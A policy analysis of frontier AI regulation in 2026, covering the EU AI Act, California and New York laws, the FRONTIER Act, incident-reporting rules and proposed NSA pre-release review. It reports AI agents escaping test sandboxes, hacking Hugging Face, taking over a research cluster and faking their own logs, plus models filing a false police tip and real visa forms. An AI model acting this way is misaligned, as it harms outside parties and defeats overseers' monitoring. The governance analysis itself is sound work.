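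A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and to decide beforehand how much risk they will accept. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it normally has to send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, reads the report but doesn't have to approve it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

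For the first year the Commission couldn't enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

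The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers, although it could ask for documents without announcing it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The possible European fines are much larger than those in the American states. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while California's limit is $1 million for each violation. However, the European duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they probably don't cover a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

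### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the most detailed version of the middle position is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. Much of it follows California's law, but it adds stronger outside checks. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

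- every frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or at its release;
- a large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, must publish a safety plan, follow it, and have an outside auditor check every year that it has done so;
- a very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

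A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for safety plans. An IVO's work would cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as the models it releases. The IVO would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't tone down the findings first.

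The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a statement with the Under Secretary and paid a fee. This is a little like a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. IAPP's *A view from DC* said the broader draft from which the bill grew relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. The FRONTIER Act does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, which goes beyond the middle position.

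| Measure | Coverage | Main duties | Outside check | Enforcer and maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety plan, report on each new model, summaries of internal risks | No audit required | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
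| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus registration with a state office | No audit required | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk assessment and reduction, security | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | European Commission; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
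| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Safety plan, report on each new model, registration | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed IVO for very large ones | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general; $1 million per violation per day for most duties |

Illinois' SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that states and countries broadly agree on the outlines of frontier regulation but still disagree over definitions and scope. Those details can affect which models a law covers. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train an equally capable hacking model with less computing power, it would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. Newsom saw much the same weakness in SB 1047.

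The bill would also take time to have any effect. Developers would have a year from enactment to publish their first plans and arrange their first audits, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those duties would not apply until January 2028. The duty to have IVO assessments would start later, a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to do them, and would never start if no suitable organisation applied.

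The FRONTIER Act requires a plan that covers the theft of a model's parameters and the response to incidents, but it doesn't mention how a developer should isolate a model during tests. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add wording on isolation in response to the Hugging Face breach and have a committee consider the bill in September.

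Representative Lori Trahan went further on 19 November with an outline of a revised bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also widen incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. The outline doesn't settle the bill's exact wording, and Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that no bill text had followed. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails for AI in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

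### OpenAI asks for national rules

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This was partly consistent with its position in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company had also published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

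OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that binding duties would cripple American developers, since one of the largest is asking for some. It is weaker evidence that the duties would be strict enough. A company that already has a safety plan and staff to maintain it gives up little by supporting a law that requires both, and a national law could also replace state laws the company likes less. Better evidence will come when Congress starts to decide how demanding the audits should be and who appoints the auditors, and OpenAI supports or opposes specific clauses.

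### Weak plans that obey the law

A company can write a plan that commits it to very little, follow it exactly and break no law. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets its risk thresholds but lets it choose the level. The law may even encourage vague plans, because a precise promise gives the attorney general more to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate" steps.

One reply is that publication exposes a weak plan. Journalists, customers and researchers can compare it with other developers' plans, and legislators can see what the industry's better companies already do. However, developers can withhold material to protect trade secrets and security, and critics would often need the details of a company's defences against misuse. Officials will also have some influence over how vague the plans can be. Ziosi lists the plans' level of detail among the choices California makes in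 implementing SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act offers a more direct answer with its minimum requirements and IVOs. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that only the very large developers would have someone judge whether their precautions were adequate. For the large developers, the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own plan. The minimum requirements, which don't exist yet, would be the main protection against a weak plan at those companies.

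Even an IVO would have to apply a difficult standard. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody has a settled method for estimating the chance that a model will cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. If a model is useful to enough people, an IVO could apply the standard correctly and still accept a considerable risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's test of unreasonable risk was also vague, but a court would have had the final say on it.

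### Whether auditors can do the job

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to go easy on it. Weil would rather require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk.

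The FRONTIER Act tries to limit the conflict of interest. Neither the yearly auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. It can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. That gives an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts, but a developer still chooses who checks it, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

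Americans for Responsible Innovation would give more of the work to the government. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government conduct the main examinations and supervise accredited private verifiers. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier for each area of risk, although developers would also choose their own. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also from the group, accepts that private assurers could gradually take over as a healthy market develops, but insists that the government keep the authority to act when they fail. Assigned verifiers would answer Weil's objection better than the FRONTIER Act's rules do. But the plan needs a federal body with enough technical staff to examine the developers, and the administration curbed the unit that came closest to being one.

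Finding skilled auditors may be harder than keeping them independent. Even METR and Redwood Research had to rely on AI agents for much of their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Yearly auditors would have more time than those investigators had, but far more to examine than one incident. Ziosi concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs hire specialists for parts of an assessment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also require the Comptroller General to report to Congress every year on the IVO market and its independence.

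The few people who know the subject also move between the companies and the institutions that judge them. The Carnegie review had contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives reports under SB 53. This shows how hard it would be to find expert auditors with no ties to the industry, though it doesn't make the review's analysis wrong.

Even independent, skilled auditors could arrive too late. About ten weeks passed between the first trouble on OpenAI's server and the day the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own model. A yearly audit or a six-monthly report could easily have missed the episode while it was happening. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the IVO to assess continuously and to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. To see the danger in time, an IVO would still have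 needed OpenAI's staff to pass on the warnings, and in June the staff who looked into one of them advised that the test could continue.

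## The case for mandatory incident reporting

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders knew nothing of the warning. Supporters of mandatory reporting want the law to require developers to disclose such warnings. Regulators can't respond to a failure they never hear about, and rival developers can't check their own systems for it.

One company's disclosure can lead another to find its own incidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found its three test breaches only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. If the law had required OpenAI to report its agents' first escape in May, Anthropic might have searched two months sooner. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, of agents doing something unauthorised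 during training or tests. About half reached an outside party. The writer, an executive at the security firm Mitiga, thinks the real number is over 80, but that is a personal tally.

Incident reporting also avoids the main complaint against licensing, which is that it delays releases. A developer can file a report while customers keep using the model.

Developers already exchange some information privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, but finds it unclear how the agreement is used in detail. This exchange also leaves out the government. Workshop slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the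 federal standards institute NIST, therefore distinguish continuous sharing among developers and others from a formal report to a public authority.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examined nine safety-critical industries and identified seven design choices for a reporting system, including who can submit reports, how much harm must have occurred, and what happens after a report is made. The 2025 paper counts near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) as incidents, but most laws now in force use a much narrower definition.

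California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

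In California's law, only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's closely. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

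Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more flexible definition of an incident in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a model, a developer would set out why it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. The definition would fit each model, but a developer would have less to report if it made fewer claims. Prototypes not meant for release wouldn't be covered, because the developer would have made no claims about them.

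Both states require anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, including developers too small for the heavier duties. The laws do not require reports from customers or from victims such as Hugging Face, though both may report voluntarily. California's portal takes confidential reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's portal opened on 10 November and will also let the public report suspected incidents, according to Infobae.

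The reporting period begins when the developer learns of an incident. In New York, it begins once the developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A National Law Review guide to the RAISE Act warns companies not to assume they can finish an investigation before reporting, since they can amend the report later.

None of these deadlines limits how long a company may take to notice an incident. In July an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic didn't detect this for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Even if the law had covered the tip, a 72-hour deadline would have started only in late September. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there.

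| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary; fines for large developers that fail to report |
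| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State office, DIGIT; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Fines for large developers that fail to report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
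| FRONTIER Act (bill), verifier's referral | Imminent catastrophic risk | The licensed verification organisation (IVO) | 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary may suspend the model |

New York requires the 24-hour notice in addition to the 72-hour report. The EU deadlines are set by the Code and start when a company learns that its model was involved. The FRONTIER Act also provides for incident reports from developers, and Lori Trahan's planned revision would widen that provision.

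California exempted the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. This protects companies that report, but rival developers will learn little from a yearly summary about how to prevent a particular failure.

### How the rules apply to the Hugging Face breach

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach had killed or injured no one, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

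KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason: the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion applies only to the item on deception, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym measured hacking. According to Mission Local's summary, METR's report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Officials could at least have asked whether this was the kind of deception the law covers, though they would still have had to find that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

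Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's text partly supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI. This doesn't prove that EU law required the notice. The breach fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the EU duties probably don't cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking. If OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by then, that model's smaller part in the attack would be a better basis for a duty to report.

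Shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference. OpenAI traced the attack to its own model on 20 July and had told both Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. If every rule had applied, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California.

A rule that also covered near misses and events during testing would have required an earlier report. A team at OpenAI partly noticed the agents' first escape onto the internet around 26 May. If a 72-hour rule had covered that escape, a report would have been due by about 29 May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The alarm on 27 June would have been a second occasion to report.

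Both dates depend on OpenAI's staff recognising what they were seeing. The staff who let the test continue after the June alarm might also have decided there was nothing to report. A rule triggered by a plain fact, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test meant to have no internet access, would depend less on their judgement.

### What GovAI would change

Zaheed Kara observes in a GovAI brief that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, the companies involved and government testers. The reporting laws contributed little to these disclosures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's Assembly, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If no reports arrive, officials can't easily tell whether companies had nothing to report or kept quiet.

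The brief makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face breach shows the purpose of most of them:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, since customers never had access to the prototype behind most of the attack.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which left out the events of May.
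4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. OpenAI's repairs on 4 July wiped the agents' message board.
6. Test safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix a failure, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

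These proposals depend on one another. If a law widened the duty to report without providing for investigations, officials would receive more reports but still have only the company's account of each incident. GovAI finds this weakness in the EU rules, which do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

OpenAI has asked California for a smaller change. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor their models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because it includes "could", probably some near misses. It would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster or the false tip to the police.

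### Open-weight models and agents

Even a wider rule for frontier developers would miss many systems that can hack. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on training compute can't account for agents, because how dangerous an agent is depends partly on how freely it acts, where it's deployed and which tools it can use. They would base the duty to report on these factors.

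Matias and Zhang also point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole supply chain that puts a model into use.

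Matias and Zhang's argument about what developers can see is strong, but it is harder to say who along the supply chain should report. A reporting duty could work for hosting companies and businesses that run powerful agents, because officials can identify them. A criminal running an open-weight model at home won't report anything, so officials would have to learn of the attack from its victims. Matias and Zhang also want a system that makes reporting cheaper, which matters more for a small business than for OpenAI.

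### The visa forms and the White House demand

The federal government began asking for reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed another failure in testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

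Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on 8 October and published a report the next day. SB 53 would not have required either step, because the applications injured nobody. OpenAI's proposed wording would not cover them either, because the model used a public form and bypassed no security controls.

Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October the task force demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), relaying a report by Axios, says the task force described disclosure as a national security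 obligation but specified no means of enforcement and no penalties in its statement. A developer that ignored the demand would therefore mainly risk angering the administration, rather than being fined.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders had warned companies against "delayed notification" and gave Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, the job of building a reporting system. Attendees discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Two days later, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to send Trump its recommendations.

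On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits their operator has set. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications and the escape in May that preceded the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count under these definitions.

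The guidance covers loss of control but excludes most misuse, because an action that an attacker directs counts as instructed. It would not cover GTG-1002's espionage campaign, for example. The task force's planned system is broader and also covers jailbreaks.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance on reporting, under which developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. They should make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agent did without permission and why. They should also keep the model's parameters, its reasoning and tamper-resistant logs where an investigation needs them. If developers followed this advice, officials would learn far more than any current American law requires developers to tell them, but a company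 with something embarrassing to hide can ignore it.

On November 4, Michael promised that the task force would soon set out all the laws that already apply to AI developers, and warned that Congress might otherwise write a regulation that could "kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a separate part on AI misuse and malfunctions (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

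### Lawsuits and safe harbours

An honest incident report may become evidence against the company that files it. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI faces this risk because California's attorney general is investigating the breach. Companies may respond by reporting as little as they can. National Law Review advises them to consider conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful details from everyone else.

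IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour against liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for participating in good faith.

The best-known example is in aviation. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports of near misses and other problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, cannot use them to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents are excluded because aircraft operators must notify federal investigators of them immediately.

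Anonymity would work less well for AI than for aviation. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of the test would often reveal which company had run it. It would be easier to copy aviation's practice of keeping the body that collects reports separate from the regulator. NIST's AI centre, which receives the voluntary reports, has no power to punish developers. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Companies may be less candid if their reports could reach political staff.

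The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 already contains a safe harbour that suits companies better. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained only through it. The Act doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a victim can still prove its case from the company's logs. A similar rule for AI would remove most of the penalty for reporting honestly and still let a victim such as Hugging Face recover its losses.

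The same Act also shows the risk of delay. Its reporting duties depend on a CISA rule, which the agency proposed in 2024 and was due to finish by October 2025. In May 2026, four years after Congress passed the Act, the website Tech Jacks Solutions still described the deadlines as proposed. An AI reporting law would take effect sooner if Congress wrote the main definitions and deadlines into the statute.

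In mid-November the task force moved towards its own safe harbour by urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is fairly thin evidence because it is a news item from a software vendor. Federal agencies can promise to limit only their own enforcement, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue unless Congress limited their claims.

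### Unpatched flaws and too many reports

Reports could also help attackers. An account of the Hugging Face breach written in July would have described flaws in software that others might also have been using, and a government database of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target. Confidentiality reduces this risk. A developer can report at once that an agent escaped, warn the software's maker privately, and withhold the working details until a patch is out. But other developers need to know quickly how the agent escaped so they can check their own tests. A rule could let the agency send them a restricted warning long before it publishes anything.

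A broad definition of an incident could bury officials in trivial reports. Apollo Research compares this to a company's own security team, which misses attacks if its definition is too narrow and wastes time if it is too wide. Officials could probably cope with control incidents, judging by the numbers so far. Even the Mitiga executive's unverified tally of 80 is small for four companies, and Anthropic found its three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Near misses could be far more common, especially when a single test launches tens of thousands of agents.

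Sorting incidents by severity would keep reporting manageable. A developer could report an escape or an attack on an outsider within days, and group minor near misses into the summaries of internal risk that it already sends California. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours a similar mixture of mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Companies and officials would need a common severity scale to do this. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as future work, so for now each developer has to decide for itself which near misses are serious.

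## The case for government review before release

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Supporters of mandatory review want the government to examine the most capable models before the public can use them, and to make developers fix any problems it finds. Under the White House's voluntary framework, officials can have a model for up to 30 days if its developer agrees. Under a mandatory review, developers could not refuse, or release the model against the officials' advice.

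### Why a developer shouldn't decide alone

Some of the harm a released model can do is irreversible. If an attacker uses a model to break into a water company, switching the model off later won't recover the stolen passwords. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. The argument for review before release is weaker for closed models, whose developers can withdraw them or tighten their safeguards once problems appear.

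A developer also collects the revenue from an early release, while hospitals and utilities pay for most of the damage if someone uses the model to attack them. Even a careful developer may hurry because it fears that a rival will release first, and a rule that makes all developers wait reduces that pressure. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model showed how "good actors" will cooperate unprompted, but that the country can't rely on every developer to do the same.

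Supporters also argue that only the government can judge some attacks. The NSA spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so it knows of techniques and weaknesses that it can't describe to a company. A model could pass every public test and still be able to reproduce an attack that only intelligence agencies have seen. Gottheimer said on 17 November that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He is right about clearances, but the government hasn't shown that it has the capacity either. Many break-ins, like those by Claude models in Anthropic's tests, require no secret knowledge to assess.

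Finally, the government already blocks models, but it has no settled procedure for doing so. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic temporarily switched both models off worldwide, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A statute with known criteria and a deadline would be easier to plan for, although a developer could face both the statutory review and export controls unless the statute also limited the export powers.

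### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and formally introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes it, the process would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
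2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The NSA has 30 days for this and may take another 30.
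5. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.
6. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that under the bill, the NSA would have "full access" and could extend a review only once. Published accounts say the bill covers the most powerful models but don't give a threshold. If the threshold is high, the bill will miss most of the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026.

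The fifth step makes the review much more than advice. Gottheimer told CBS News, in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, that the government should be able to answer "This is OK" or "Make these changes". Some changes, such as a stricter filter, would be easy. But an NSA recommendation to remove a model's ability to write exploits could amount to a refusal, because the developer might have no way to comply without ruining the model as a programming tool.

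The review also focuses more on what a model can do than on what it tends to do. It will identify a model that can hack, whether a person or the model itself would start the attack. But an examiner who looks only for dangerous abilities could miss the persistence and the readiness to exceed instructions that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

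### How long a developer might wait

Suppose a developer submits a new model on 1 March and a substantial update on 1 September. The table shows the earliest release date for each, assuming any changes the NSA recommends take three weeks.

| Course of the review | New model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| NSA finishes in 30 days and recommends no changes | 31 March | 1 October |
| NSA takes the extension and recommends no changes | 30 April | 31 October |
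| NSA takes the extension and recommends changes | 21 May | 21 November |
| The changes themselves count as a substantial modification and need a second 60-day review | 20 July | 20 January |
| NSA takes the extension and misses the deadline | 30 April | 31 October |

If each release were reviewed once, the NSA could hold the two for a total of 120 days, or 60 if it never took the extension. The actual delay would be shorter if the developer submitted the model while still preparing the launch. The fourth row depends on whether a developer would have to resubmit a model after repairing it, which the regulations would need to settle. If so, the first release would wait 141 days. Letting the NSA check only the repairs would avoid most of that.

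A shortage of reviewers could also leave some models unexamined. Suppose that the NSA can examine two models at a time, each examination takes 30 days, and six models arrive on the same day. Using its extensions, the NSA finishes two models by day 30 and two more by day 60. The last two reach their deadline unexamined, and their developers may release them. Under a true licence, which would require positive approval, those two would wait until day 90. The NSA could reduce the risk by examining the most capable models first, though a developer with something to hide would still have a reason to submit when the agency was busy.

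### Licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman argued early for licensing, telling a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before release and report incidents. The framework would have put companies under continuing supervision, whereas review under Gottheimer's bill covers one model at a time.

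Five senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney, proposed a narrower approach in December 2024. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to evaluate models for national security risks, and would have banned the deployment of risky ones. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

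Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Anyone who deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill doesn't require the department to approve each model, so a developer that cooperated could deploy one that had done badly in the tests. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

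Others would put the burden of proof on the developer. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said in 2025 that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe" (The Washington Times, 2025). Gottheimer's bill would require much less, since a model could be released if the NSA ran out of time to review it.

### The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks

In September 2026 a Senate bill briefly seemed likely to go further than any of these. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. The negotiators were the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. According to LaCasse, their main prompt was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human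 extinction.

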